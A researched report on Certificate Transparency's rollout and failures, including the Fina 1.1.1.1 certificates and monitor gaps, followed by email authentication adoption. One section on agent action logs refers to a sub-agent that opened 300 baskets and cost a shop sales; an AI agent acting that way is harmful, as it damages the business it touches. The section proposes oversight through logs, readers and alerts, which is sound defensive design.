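| Date | Browser | Certificates covered | Penalty if unlogged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | None | None (RFC 6962 published) | None |
| Early 2015 | Chrome | Extended Validation | Company name disappears from the address bar |
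| Autumn 2016 | Chrome | Symantec's, if issued from June 2016 | Blocked connection |
| September 2017 | Chrome | Those of sites that opt in | Blocked connection |
| July 2018 | Chrome | All public ones issued after 30 April 2018 | Blocked connection |
| October 2018 onwards | Apple | All public ones issued from 15 October 2018 | Failed connection, including in apps |
| February 2025 | Firefox 135, desktop | All from CAs that Mozilla trusts | Blocked connection |
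| November 2025 | Firefox 145, Android | All from CAs that Mozilla trusts | Blocked connection |

Extended Validation (EV) certificates cost more because the CA also checks the applicant's legal identity. In return, Chrome used to display the company's name beside the web address. From 2015, Chrome stopped displaying the name if the EV certificate was unlogged, but the site still worked and visitors saw no warning. The penalty was small, but it removed the visible feature that customers were paying for, so CAs had a commercial reason to log their EV certificates.

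Symantec got a harsher rule after it issued 187 certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. It was one of the largest CAs, so this rule also brought a large part of the web into the logs. The general rule covers every publicly trusted certificate issued after 30 April 2018, according to Google's *Certificate Transparency in Chrome*. A dishonest CA could have backdated a certificate to escape it. But using the issue date meant that nobody had to replace a working certificate early, and the exempt ones expired within a few years.

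DigiCert (2018), another large CA, reported that Apple's rule would also apply only to new certificates and that Apple had borrowed Chrome's list of acceptable logs. Apple's requirement also affected apps outside the browser. A non-compliant certificate can break an app's connection to its servers, according to the policy text in *Apple's Next CT Policy Update* (2021).

Firefox began enforcing Certificate Transparency more than six years after Chrome's general rule. Mozilla's *SecurityEngineering/Certificate Transparency* page records another staged rollout, from the daily test version to the beta and then to ordinary users. By then, there were few sites left for enforcement to break. Keeler told website operators that sites that worked in Chrome and Safari should work in Firefox without changes.

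The Android date is less certain. Mozilla's *Firefox for Android Release Notes* (2025) announced enforcement in version 145, released on 11 November. Soon afterwards, a user reported in Mozilla's *CT not enforced if no SCTs is sent* that this version still opened a test site that sent no SCTs, while the desktop version refused to open it. Mozilla had neither confirmed nor rejected the report two days later.

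### How much of the web complied

The main study of the rollout is *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* by Stark, Sleevi and colleagues (2019). Six of its eight authors worked at Google and one at Cloudflare, which was logging its customers' certificates voluntarily. They were therefore assessing a project that their own employers had backed, but few outsiders could have obtained Chrome's data. They used five sources:

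- usage statistics from Chrome, which then had more than two billion installations, showing how many connections came with valid SCTs;
- detailed error reports from users who had agreed to send them, including the site's name and whether the user ignored the warning;
- records from Google's web crawler for three lists of websites, ranging from 10,000 to 1.9 million entries;
- the contents of 36 logs;
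- 75 threads about logging errors on Chrome's help forum.

The share of the web that complied in early 2018 depends on what one counts.

| What was counted | Share complying with Chrome's policy |
|---|---|
| Requests made by Chrome | 71.1% |
| Encrypted connections made by Chrome | 63.2% |
| Encrypted sites among the 10,000 most popular | 54.0% |
| Encrypted sites in the HTTP Archive list (459,000 sites in all) | 43.2% |
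| Encrypted sites in the Chrome User Experience Report (1.9 million sites in all) | 36.0% |

Coverage was higher by traffic than by site because a few large sites carry much of the traffic. At the time, only 15% of connections would have incurred a penalty for non-compliance, so roughly three quarters of the compliant connections complied before any rule applied to them.

Stark and colleagues sorted compliant sites into categories, which can overlap, to find out why they complied. Among compliant sites in the 10,000 most popular, the largest category, at 42.4%, had certificates that Cloudflare had obtained for them and logged even though no browser required it. Symantec certificates accounted for 26.8% and EV certificates for 13.4%, and Chrome already penalised both kinds if they were not logged. GlobalSign, a CA that had started logging all its certificates in autumn 2017 to prepare for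 Chrome's general rule, accounted for 10.3%.

Nykvist, Sjöström and colleagues, in *Server-side Adoption of Certificate Transparency* (2018), measured the same thing from outside Google. They tried to connect to each of the million most popular domains in May and October 2017, before the general rule took effect. Of the sites with valid certificates, 23.5% sent SCTs in May and 26.3% in October. Among the top 100, the share was above 60%.

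Their breakdown by certificate type is better evidence of the penalties' effect than the totals. In October, 99.0% of sites with EV certificates sent SCTs, against 15.1% of sites with the cheapest type, which mostly faced no penalty. EV customers and the CAs that serve them differ in other ways, so the penalty may not explain the entire gap. But Stark and colleagues found that most CAs began logging EV certificates only in the month before Chrome's deadline, although Google had announced the plan more than a year earlier.

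Adoption among issuers followed the same pattern. In October 2017, about 120,000 sites had SCTs embedded in their certificates, and about 78,000 of these used RapidSSL, GeoTrust, Thawte or Symantec, all brands owned by Symantec. Meanwhile, the number of sites with Let's Encrypt certificates and no SCTs rose from 52,891 to 65,635. Let's Encrypt, a free CA, faced no special penalty, and it later became a major operator of logs.

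The October figure is well below the 43.2% that Stark and colleagues found three months later on the HTTP Archive list, which also derives from the million most popular sites. Differences in the lists and methods are a likelier explanation than fast growth in adoption, since Chrome's traffic statistics were nearly flat over those months.

### What broke, and what users did about it

In the week ending 1 February 2018, the compliance rate among connections for which Chrome required proof of logging rounded to 100.0%. Missing or invalid proof caused 0.02% of full-page certificate warnings. Chrome began enforcing the requirement for all new certificates in late July. By the week ending 2 September, the requirement covered 42.6% of connections, of which 99.5% complied, and logging problems caused 3.4% of full-page certificate warnings.

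That is a large relative increase from a tiny base. If 0.5% of 42.6% of connections failed, Chrome was blocking about one connection in 500. Users would not have noticed every failure, because a page makes many connections and some only load a tracking pixel. However, blocking a connection that carries an essential script can make the page unusable.

CAs caused most of the problems that the study could trace. When Chrome's rule for Symantec took effect in 2016, several popular websites stopped working because of an option that removed full domain names from the logged certificate. Symantec had meant the option for private sites, but large public websites had selected it by accident. Logging problems rose to 1.2% of certificate errors in early September, then fell to 0.3% by mid-October as sites corrected the mistake.

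The same option still accounted for eight of the ten sites with the most errors in one week of July 2018. In the other two cases the CA had embedded too few SCTs or drawn them from too few operators, probably because of a mistake in its software. In September all ten sites, eight of them government sites, sent no SCTs, evidently because their CAs hadn't implemented logging despite years of notice. Ten sites are a small sample, but in these cases the site's owner could do little except ask the CA for a new certificate or find another CA.

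CAs varied widely in how often they embedded SCTs in EV certificates. Between January 2015 and July 2018, Verizon's certificate business issued 8,556 EV certificates and embedded SCTs in only six. Symantec omitted them from 1,923 of 495,528, or about 0.4% (the paper's table prints 3.9%). Visitors rarely noticed either failure, because the only penalty was a missing company name.

In one week of July 2018, users clicked through 47.8% of Chrome's warnings about logging errors, compared with 28.0% of all certificate warnings that Chrome let them bypass and 4.9% of warnings about phishing or malware. The rate for logging errors was similar in September. The logging warning looked almost identical to other certificate warnings, and Stark and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. Users may have seen it on familiar sites, such as banks and government portals, and correctly judged that the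 sites were genuine. They would presumably also click through the warning in a real attack on a familiar site.

On the help forum, 60% of the threads contained a wrong explanation or fix, such as disabling antivirus software. In 19%, users had found that the site worked in another browser or said they would switch to one. Many of the threads came from a bug in outdated copies of Chrome that rejected properly logged certificates, and people who post on help forums aren't typical users. Still, the threads show that the first browser to enforce a rule risks losing users to browsers that don't enforce it, where those users would no longer have the rule's protection.

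### Why it worked

Stark and colleagues attribute the high coverage and low error rate to three features of the rollout. One is that a few organisations could do the work for everyone else. When a CA began embedding SCTs, all its new customers complied without changing their servers. According to Google's *Certificate Transparency* guidance for site operators, virtually every public CA now does this by default.

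They contrast this with HTTP Public Key Pinning, another defence against bad certificates, in which each site told browsers which keys to accept. Site owners found it very hard to configure, few used it, and Chrome decided to drop it. This is only one comparison, and pinning was also riskier because a mistake could lock visitors out of a site. But Nykvist and colleagues found a similar pattern within Certificate Transparency itself. About 81% of the sites that sent SCTs in October 2017 used embedded ones, which need no work on the server. Only 25 sites in the whole sample used the most awkward method, which relies on a separate status message from the CA.

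When the work is concentrated, one mistake can affect many certificates. In April 2021 Apple began to require three SCTs in longer-lived certificates, but GlobalSign kept issuing some with two. GlobalSign's *Certificates non-compliant with Apple Certificate Transparency Policy* records that the CA learned of this two days later and describes failed connections. Hardenize reported that Apple wouldn't enforce the change until its next software updates, so the damage may have been limited.

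Their next explanation is enforcement in stages. Each stage exposed a manageable number of faults, and a fault found before the rule applied didn't affect anyone. In mid-2017 a company with many websites sent SCTs from a log so new that slightly older copies of Chrome didn't recognise it. Nobody saw an error, because Chrome didn't yet require logging for those sites. Google also softened the EV stage with a list of certificates that were already in a log but carried no SCTs. The list initially preserved the company name on more than 70% of EV connections. Google removed the list in 2017, when few sites still needed it.

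The remaining explanation is that each browser maker could decide how to apply the rule. Google could respond to a faulty log by freezing it, which left existing SCTs valid, or by disqualifying it, which left a certificate valid if it had enough SCTs from other logs. It reserved complete distrust for the worst cases. In February 2017, a log run by the security company Venafi published two inconsistent versions of itself after an Amazon outage. An outside researcher's monitor detected the conflict, and Google disqualified the log from that point on. Google estimated that this affected fewer than 2,000 certificates, and logging problems stayed at about 0.05% of certificate errors.

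The margin was smaller in February 2018, when disqualifying both Google's Pilot log and Symantec's main log would have invalidated certificates on 458 of the 10,000 most popular sites, or 12% of the sites that complied. A browser maker whose only option was to distrust a log completely might have hesitated to punish one at all.

The study can't separate these three explanations, because all three were present at once. They also depended on a browser popular enough for CAs to obey. Stark and colleagues doubt that logging would have spread without large companies such as Google and Cloudflare, and warn that similar schemes might fail without comparable sponsors. In Firefox, by comparison, an experimental version of Certificate Transparency had been disabled for more than a year because it slowed connections, and some Firefox developers doubted that the benefits justified the work.

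Google had more influence than its browser share alone would indicate. Its engineers wrote the standard and ran several of the main logs, and for years Chrome required at least one SCT from a Google log. In *Chrome CT Policy Update*, O'Brien (2022) announced that this requirement would end for certificates issued from 15 April 2022, explaining that it had provided stability while the system was new. Chrome now requires SCTs from two different operators, and neither has to be Google. But Firefox still takes its list of trusted logs from Google's, so when Google drops a log, both browsers are affected.

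### The second version that almost nobody adopted

In December 2021 the Internet Engineering Task Force published version 2.0 of the standard, RFC 9162, which formally replaced the original. Its improvements included a choice of hash functions and a way for servers to send an inclusion proof along with an SCT. It also changed the precertificate format, the way to identify a log, the structure of log entries, and the commands for submitting certificates. These changes were incompatible with version 1, so CAs, logs, browsers and monitors would all have needed new software.

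Nearly three years later, participants in a 2024 discussion on Let's Encrypt's forum, *Certificate Transparency versions and status of CTv2*, couldn't name any log that used version 2. Google and Apple accepted only version 1 logs, and one participant called version 2 "DOA" (dead on arrival). The thread is anecdotal evidence, but the *Certificate Transparency* page on MDN, a widely used reference for web developers, also describes browser implementations as based on the obsolete standard.

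The two versions came from the same standards body and had the same lead author. Version 1 spread when Chrome began to penalise certificates without it. No browser penalised anyone for staying with version 1, and browsers would have rejected certificates from a CA that switched to version 2 alone.

A smaller redesign succeeded in the meantime. *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API* (Valsorda, 2024) announced a cheaper way to run logs, developed with Let's Encrypt. The new design changes how monitors read a log but keeps the version 1 method of submitting certificates, so CAs can work almost as before. Google's rules for logs now allow both designs. Aas (2025) announced that Let's Encrypt would stop writing to its old logs on 30 November 2025 and close them three months later. Website owners and visitors would not have to do anything, according to the announcement.

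### The rules now

Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires a certificate valid for up to 180 days to carry SCTs from two logs, and a longer-lived one to carry SCTs from three. At least two of the SCTs must come from logs with different operators, and at least one must come from a log that Chrome still accepts at the time of the check. The others may come from logs that Google has since retired. If the server sends the SCTs separately, Chrome requires two from currently accepted logs with different operators. From version 148, Chrome no longer accepts SCTs delivered through the CA's status message.

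Apple also requires two or three SCTs, depending on the certificate's lifetime, and Chrome adopted its current numbers in 2022 partly to match Apple's. Firefox essentially requires two.

These rules have deliberate gaps. Chrome stops enforcing logging if its list of logs is more than 70 days old, because an outdated browser might otherwise reject good certificates recorded in new logs. Tong (2026), in *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple’s CT Policy*, notes that Firefox has the same limit but couldn't find one in Apple's published rules. Firefox also exempts CAs that a user or employer has added to the browser, so a company can run a private CA for its own network without publishing the names of its internal servers.

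A public CA may also issue an unlogged certificate. Google's policy doesn't treat this as misconduct, but the certificate won't work in Chrome. Some customers have wanted unlogged certificates because logging reveals every domain name on the certificate. According to *Chrome Policy Update 2026*, by the certificate seller Certera, DigiCert planned to stop letting customers opt out of logging as of 1 June 2026. Logging is therefore near universal for websites that people visit in a browser, but not for all certificates. The browsers also don't check whether anyone reads the logs.

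## Certificate logs that nobody read: the 1.1.1.1 certificates

In September 2025 Cloudflare learned that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, had been issuing certificates for 1.1.1.1, one of Cloudflare's best-known addresses, without permission. The earliest dated from February 2024. Fina had submitted the certificates to public logs, where anyone could have found them, including Cloudflare, which runs logs itself and offers its customers a service that looks for unauthorized certificates.

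### Twelve certificates in eighteen months

The address 1.1.1.1 belongs to a DNS resolver, which looks up the numeric address behind a domain name. Millions of devices use this resolver, and those that encrypt their lookups check its certificate before trusting its answers. An attacker who had a false certificate and could intercept a device's traffic might read its lookups and send the device to fake websites.

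Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) counts twelve certificates issued between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said its staff had entered the wrong IP address while testing. The certificates did look like tests, since they named a fictional company, TEST D.D., and mostly unregistered domains such as test11.hr. Fina revoked five within an hour of issue. The other seven stayed valid for between nine days and more than three months.

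A false certificate only works on devices that trust its issuer. The default lists of trusted CAs from Microsoft and an EU trust service provider included Fina, but those from Android, Apple, Mozilla and Chrome did not. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, but it concedes that it probably couldn't detect interception between a user and its servers, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring. Fina said that it had kept the private keys in a controlled environment and destroyed them, but Cloudflare can't verify this.

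Nobody raised the alarm about the certificates for more than eighteen months, and outsiders were the first to notice them. Somebody posted about them on Hacker News, a technology forum, on 1 September. Cloudflare's vulnerability programme received reports on 2 and 3 September, but staff misclassified both. Later on 3 September, Cloudflare's team saw a report on a public mailing list. The same day, Youfu Zhang (2025) told Mozilla's security list in *Incident Report* that three of the certificates were still valid. Cloudflare notified Fina and Microsoft within 80 minutes of seeing the mailing-list report. Microsoft began blocking the certificates that evening, and Fina revoked the last three the next morning, less than a day after Cloudflare saw the report.

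Cloudflare's monitor missed the certificates because it didn't send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Staff might have overlooked such alerts anyway, because Cloudflare hadn't set up enough filtering and had too many names and certificates for them to review every alert by hand. Cloudflare also hadn't turned on alerts for all its domains, because too many of the alerts were irrelevant.

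### Recording and monitoring

Recording a certificate makes it possible to find, but monitoring requires somebody to look for it and be able to tell whether it is wrong. Browsers enforce only the recording. The log can't do the monitoring, because it receives a certificate with a valid signature from a recognised CA and can't check whether the domain's owner ordered it.

Google expects site operators to look for unauthorised certificates for their own domains, and browser makers and the wider community to check that CAs follow the rules. Cloudflare was the site operator here, and its alerts didn't work. Chrome, Apple and Mozilla had little reason to watch Fina, a CA they didn't trust, but Microsoft did trust it and had more reason to watch. Microsoft couldn't have known which certificates Cloudflare had ordered, but anyone could have spotted the unregistered domain names in Fina's certificates,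 which were a sign that Fina wasn't checking who controlled them.

The certificates were logged partly by luck. Most DNS software doesn't require proof of logging, so they would have worked there unlogged. Ristic (2026), in *The Certificate Transparency Visibility Gap*, points out that the Baseline Requirements, the industry's main rules for issuing certificates, don't require logging. Microsoft's policy would have required it, but Microsoft changed the policy before it took effect, according to a participant in the thread for Ayer's (2025) *Ongoing CT Logging Mistakes by CAs*. DigiCert told its customers that Google would require CAs in Chrome's root programme to log every certificate from 15 June 2026. That rule wouldn't have covered Fina, which Chrome didn't trust.

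### Do monitors return everything?

Few domain owners could read the logs themselves. Li, Lin and colleagues (2019) calculated in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* that even the smallest adequate set of logs grew by about 28 GB a day in the second half of 2018. Most owners therefore depend on other companies' monitors, where they can search for certificates by domain name.

Li and colleagues tested five of these services on the 1,000 most popular websites and 5,000 chosen at random from the rest of the top million. There is no authoritative list of every certificate for a domain, so they combined the results from all five monitors and measured how much of the combined set each had missed.

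| Monitor | Certificates missed, top 1,000 sites | Sites with incomplete results (of 982 with certificates) | Certificates missed, sites ranked 500,001 to 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 12.6% | 120 | 0.2% |
| crt.sh | 14.4% | 104 | 0.8% |
| Facebook | 34.0% | 289 | 6.0% |
| SSLMate | 47.1% | 164 | 0.9% |
| Google | 52.3% | 546 | 6.7% |

The causes were mostly ordinary. Some entries had waited in crt.sh's backlog for days and others for more than a year. Censys had lost entries during a data migration. Google's monitor often left out certificates that were in the logs only as precertificates, the drafts that CAs submit before issuing a certificate. Some services also capped the number of results or rejected searches for very large domains.

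Andrew Ayer, SSLMate's founder, disputes the findings. In *Reliability of Monitors*, a discussion started by Kimura (2023), Ayer wrote that the researchers had read only the first page of multi-page results, used an undocumented interface and counted certificates that no browser would accept. They had fixed some of these problems before publication, but Ayer still considered their method of matching precertificates to certificates faulty. By his account, they never produced a valid, properly logged certificate that SSLMate had missed.

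Ayer has a commercial interest, but the 47.1% is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer would miss, because a few huge domains dominate it. Amazonaws.com alone had about 43,000 certificates, and SSLMate blocks searches for it by default because they take a lot of computing resources. The number of sites with incomplete results is more informative, and for SSLMate it falls to 15 in the sample of 1,000 less popular sites.

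Li and colleagues avoided most of these problems in a smaller experiment. They searched for 102 certificates they had obtained for their own test domains, so they knew what each monitor should return. Four monitors, including SSLMate, returned all 102 within eight hours. Facebook's monitor was still missing 21 about four weeks after the first batch, and someone relying on it would have had no sign that any were missing.

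A later study, *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024), compared six monitors over 52 days in early 2020 and found 14 potential flaws. Entrust's search, for instance, was case-sensitive, so an attacker could have hidden a false certificate by writing the domain as "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm". The study proposes "watchers", programs that continually compare monitors' results, because Certificate Transparency has no other mechanism for inspecting monitors.

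*Analyzing Compliance and Complications of Integrating Internationalized X.509 Certificates* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined 34.8 million certificates containing international text. About 249,000 broke the formatting rules, and the researchers showed that an attacker could use malformed text to hide certain forged certificates from monitors. They found no evidence that anyone had done so. Monitoring delays also persist. In December 2025, Ayer had to link to another copy of a faulty certificate because crt.sh, which Cloudflare had relied on during the Fina investigation, still hadn't picked it up.

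One participant in Kimura's discussion argued that users of a free monitor have no grounds for complaint, and that the remedy is a contract with a paid one, which can guarantee complete results and compensate customers if it fails. Such a contract is reasonable for a bank, but most website owners will never sign one.

### What it costs to keep a log

By late 2025, SSLMate's copy of all the logs took up 51 terabytes, according to *CAs are issuing broken certificates again*. Log operators limit each log's size by *temporal sharding*, in which each log, or shard, accepts only certificates that expire within a set period, such as six months. Once all of a shard's certificates have expired, the operator can close it.

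Logs are expensive to run even when they are sharded. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) puts Let's Encrypt's cloud bill for its logs at nearly seven figures a year. Each six-month shard held 7 to 10 terabytes in a single database, and a test log failed when it reached the database's 16-terabyte limit. Monitors sometimes overloaded the logs by trying to download everything. Limiting their downloads protected the logs but slowed the search for bad certificates. Important logs also repeatedly failed to publish entries within the promised 24 hours, and browsers can distrust a log for this.

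The newer static design stores a log as ordinary files called tiles, each holding 256 hashes or certificates. Any web server or cache can deliver them, so reads put no load on the database. The log also adds a certificate to its tree before it returns the signed timestamp, so it can't miss the publication deadline. *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log* reports that a static log costs Valsorda's company $10,000 a year, although it held only 314 gigabytes of compressed data in June 2026.

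*Static Certificate Transparency*, by the certificate search service MerkleMap, disputes the saving. It argues that Let's Encrypt was overpaying and that an old-style log of that size should cost at most $200,000 a year on Amazon's cloud and under $20,000 on dedicated hardware. MerkleMap refuses to support the new design.

That refusal matters because monitors need new software to read static logs. *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (McPherrin, 2025) warned that monitors without it would be left with a partial view. Chrome initially required each certificate to also appear in at least one old-style log, which gave monitors time to adapt. *Discussion* (DeBlasio, 2025) proposed on behalf of Chrome's team to drop that requirement, and reported that many major monitors could now read both kinds of log. Any monitor that can't will miss certificates that appear only in static logs.

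Closing logs also causes confusion. In January 2026 an operator took an expired shard offline before Chrome had retired it, which set off alarms at monitors. The operator restored it "to help prevent alert fatigue" (*Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*, 2026). Losing data is worse, and Valsorda warns that even backups are useless because restoring one would remove entries that the operator had already promised to publish.

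Few organisations run Certificate Transparency logs. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) lists eight: Cloudflare, DigiCert, Geomys, Google, IPng Networks, Let's Encrypt, Sectigo and TrustAsia. Valsorda, who runs Geomys, calls the list "uncomfortably short". Suvorov (2026) found in *Static CT Logs* that most static logs ran one of two programs, so a single bug could affect several operators at once.

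### Catching a log that shows two versions

Comparing signed roots, a practice called *gossip*, would expose a log that gave the shop one tree and Dana's browser another. More simply, the log's operator could sign a timestamp for the false certificate and never add the certificate to any tree. Gossip can't detect that, because everyone sees the same root.

*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) modelled these attacks with software that searches for flaws in security protocols. In the basic system, outsiders could reliably identify whoever was responsible for a false certificate only if the log was honest. Adding gossip didn't remove that condition. Auditing the timestamps that browsers receive did remove it, because the audit reveals missing entries.

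Browsers don't ask the log for an inclusion proof, partly because the request would reveal which site the user was visiting. Instead, Chrome sends Google a random sample of timestamps from users who have opted in, and Google checks them. Treitz found no such auditing in Firefox or Safari. An attack on one person could easily fall outside the sample, and Google also runs logs itself.

Google also monitors logs for missing entries and inconsistent trees in near real time, and its engineers aim to respond to incidents within 24 hours. Outsiders run similar checks. Li and colleagues examined the results of one gossip project in 2018 and found no log giving monitors conflicting views. Another safeguard is *witnessing*, in which an independent party signs a log's root only after checking that it extends the last one. Browsers don't yet require a witness's signature on certificate logs. McPherrin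 describes witnessing as a growing link between different kinds of transparency logs.

The Fina certificates didn't depend on any of this. As far as anyone knows, the logs behaved correctly throughout.

### What an agent action log would need

Even if the firm behind the sub-agent in the water filter example had recorded all 300 baskets in a signed, tamper-evident log, the shop would have lost an afternoon's sales unless somebody had read the entries in time.

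A log of agents' actions therefore needs a named person or team whose job is to read it and respond. The operator is the obvious choice for its own agents, since it can stop them. But it may not know that 300 baskets are a problem for this shop, so the shop or its web gateway needs a reader too. Each should publish a contact address that reaches someone able to act. Cloudflare had a reporting channel but still lost more than a day because staff misclassified the reports.

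The shop also needs a way to search the log. Certificates are fairly easy to search because each one lists the domain it affects. An agent's log might be organised by agent, user or task, none of which the shop knows. The log would also have to record the affected service under every name that service uses, including its IP addresses. A public log would expose what Dana buys, so the shop should have to prove that it controls its domain and then receive only entries about itself.

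Finally, the log needs an alert, because the shop won't run a query until it suspects something. An alert for every agent visit would repeat Cloudflare's mistake. It would be more useful to alert the shop when one agent opens, say, more than 20 baskets in ten minutes. The shop would have to adjust that number to its normal traffic. It could test the alert as Li and colleagues tested monitors, by having a known agent open 21 baskets within ten minutes and checking whether anyone responds.

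## Email authentication: two decades from optional records to mailbox requirements

Email started from a worse position than web certificates, which all carried their issuer's signature long before public logs existed. An email could arrive with any sender's address and no signature. Engineers introduced the first widely used check on senders in 2003, and for about twenty years most domain owners could ignore it and its successors. Between February 2024 and May 2025, Google, Yahoo and Microsoft made these checks compulsory for large senders.

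### Two sender addresses, neither of them checked

Mail servers pass messages to one another using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which dates from the early 1980s. The sending server first sends an *envelope address*, where error messages should go. It then transmits the message, including the From line that Dana sees in her inbox. The sender can write anything in either place, because SMTP has no step for the receiving server to check them. In *Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM*, Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) call authentication an afterthought in email's design.

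The two addresses often differ for good reasons. A shop may pay a mailing company to send its order confirmations, and the mailing company wants to receive the error messages. A receiver therefore can't refuse every message whose envelope and From addresses differ.

### One message through SPF, DKIM and DMARC

Suppose the shop that sells water filters owns shop.example, and a mailing company at mailer.example sends its order confirmations. The shop publishes three records in the DNS, the public directory where receivers can look up information about a domain:

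```
shop.example                 v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 -all
s1._domainkey.shop.example   v=DKIM1; k=rsa; p=MIIBIjANBgkq...
_dmarc.shop.example          v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@shop.example
```

A *Sender Policy Framework* (SPF) record lists the servers that may send mail for a domain. The shop lists one server of its own, and "-all" means no other server has permission. An owner who is less sure can write "~all", which marks other servers as suspicious without ruling them out. The receiver looks up the domain in the envelope address, so SPF doesn't check the From line.

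With *DomainKeys Identified Mail* (DKIM), the sending server digitally signs the message body and some of the headers, including the From line, and names the signing domain. The receiver fetches that domain's public key from the DNS and verifies the signature. DKIM has no rule for unsigned messages, which may be forgeries or may come from a sender who doesn't use DKIM.

*Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance* (DMARC) ties these checks to the From line. A message passes DMARC if

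(SPF passes and its domain matches the From domain) or (DKIM passes and its domain matches the From domain).

By default a subdomain counts as a match, so a signature from news.shop.example matches shop.example. The "p" tag gives the owner's policy for messages that fail, which can be *none* (take no action), *quarantine* (treat as spam) or *reject* (refuse the message). The "rua" tag gives an address where receivers can send summary reports, normally once a day.

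Here are a genuine order confirmation and a forgery:

| | Genuine message | Forgery |
|---|---|---|
| From line | orders@shop.example | orders@shop.example |
| Envelope address | bounces@mailer.example | x@attacker.example |
| SPF | Passes for mailer.example | Passes for attacker.example |
| DKIM | Passes for shop.example | Passes for attacker.example |
| Match with the From domain | DKIM matches | Neither matches |
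| DMARC | Pass | Fail, so the policy is reject |

The attacker has set up SPF and DKIM correctly for a domain of their own, so both checks pass. Only the comparison with the From line exposes the forgery. If the shop had chosen *none*, the receiver would have had no instruction to stop the message, although its spam filter might have stopped it anyway. The shop would still have learned of the forgery from its next report.

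Other settings can undo a strict policy. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an owner who sets *reject* for the main domain but *none* for its subdomains, which lets an attacker send email from an invented address such as help@support.shop.example. Owners could also apply a policy to only a percentage of failing messages, but an attacker can get around this by sending more messages.

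### From 8,890 policy records to 458,467

In April 2015, Durumeric and colleagues looked up the email authentication records for the domains of the million most popular websites. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) reports a similar count for July 2026.

| Domains in the top million with | April 2015 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An SPF record | 401,356 | about 618,000 |
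| A DMARC record | 8,890 | 458,467 |
| A DMARC policy of quarantine or reject | 2,429 | about 215,000 |

The two counts use different rankings of websites, and many of these domains don't handle mail at all. But the number of DMARC records rose about fiftyfold, far more than a change of list could explain. SPF was already common in 2015 and grew slowly. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck, 2025) cites a figure of about 37% of top domains with SPF records in 2014, and found them on 60.2% of the top million in the first half of 2023.

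Authentication covered a much larger share of mail than of domains. Durumeric and colleagues reported that 94.4% of the messages Gmail received in April 2015 passed SPF, DKIM or both. A few large providers that had already set up authentication sent much of that mail. Even so, only 26.1% of messages came from domains with a DMARC record, and 14.4% from domains with a policy of quarantine or reject. When a domain had no DMARC record, Gmail had no published policy it could use to judge whether a missing signature was normal for that sender. Google's later announcements give percentage changes in unauthenticated mail, not its share of all mail, so they can't extend this series.

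Current estimates of DMARC adoption among domains depend heavily on the sample. Länge and colleagues scanned 100,000 of the most popular domains every day from April to December 2025, and the share with a DMARC record rose from 55.6% to 58.4%. DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* (2026) covers about 5.5 million domains and finds records on 30.4% and enforcing policies on 12.8%. Popularity can't explain every difference, because EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) gives 52.1% for 1.8 million domains, higher than Berezin's figure for a shorter list. DMARCguard and EasyDMARC both sell email security services, and their lists and counting methods may differ from Berezin's.

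Researchers also disagree about what counts as enforcement. The Internet Society found that, among the 99,300 top domains it studied, 64.0% of those publishing DMARC records asked receivers to quarantine or reject messages that failed authentication. In a similar sample, Länge and colleagues classed 51.2% of valid records as having no effect on forgeries. They counted a record as *none* if its subdomain policy was *none*, which probably explains part of the gap.

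An SPF record can also be too permissive to be useful. Czybik and colleagues found that 34.7% of domains allowed more than 100,000 IP addresses to send mail in their name, and their case study showed that such records make forgery easier. Durumeric and colleagues had seen the same problem in 2015 and linked it to the move to cloud providers, whose customers share blocks of addresses. If the shop authorises a whole block, another customer on it may be able to pass SPF as the shop. DKIM doesn't have this weakness, because the other customer lacks the shop's private key.

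### Why so many domains stop at "none"

DMARC's designers meant *none* as a trial period. The domain owner reads the reports, identifies every legitimate service that sends mail in the domain's name, and fixes the ones that fail authentication. For a medium-sized company, these services might include a payroll provider, a help desk and a newsletter service that the marketing team signed up for years ago. DMARCguard quotes guidance from Britain's cybersecurity agency that most organisations report they can move beyond *none* after about six to eight weeks.

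In practice, few domains move from monitoring to enforcement. At the start of the study by Länge and colleagues, 19,625 domains had an effective DMARC policy of *none* and a reporting address. Eight months later, only about 11% of them had moved to a consistent policy of *quarantine* or *reject* while still requesting reports.

One reason is that the owner bears most of the risk of tightening the policy. Invoices or password resets sent by a forgotten service may disappear, and forwarded messages and mailing lists can fail too. Much of the benefit goes to strangers who would otherwise have received a forgery. A reader who runs mail servers for family members replied to Berezin's article that quarantine might make existing delivery problems worse, and that there was no time to process the reports. Berezin answered that free software could read them after an evening's work. That is reasonable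 advice for a hobbyist, but a company still has to find out who owns each service in the reports.

Many owners don't seem to have started a trial. In Berezin's data, 58,064 domains publish exactly "v=DMARC1; p=none;" and another 32,682 publish the same text without the last semicolon, together about a fifth of all DMARC records. These records contain no reporting address, so their owners receive no reports that could help them choose a stricter policy. Berezin concludes that people copied the text to satisfy a checklist.

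The checklist came from the mailbox providers, since Google, Yahoo and Microsoft all accept a policy of *none*. dmarcian's *The Rise of DMARC Adoption* reports that the vast majority of domains that joined during the 2024 surge stayed at *none*, and predicts that they will remain there until Google or Yahoo requires a stricter policy. dmarcian sells help with moving to stricter policies, so it has an interest in such a requirement, but Berezin's figures are consistent with its report. The share of DMARC records with an enforcing policy fell by 0.44 percentage points in the thirty days before the July 2026 snapshot. That doesn't necessarily mean that owners were relaxing their policies, since new records at *none* would also lower the share.

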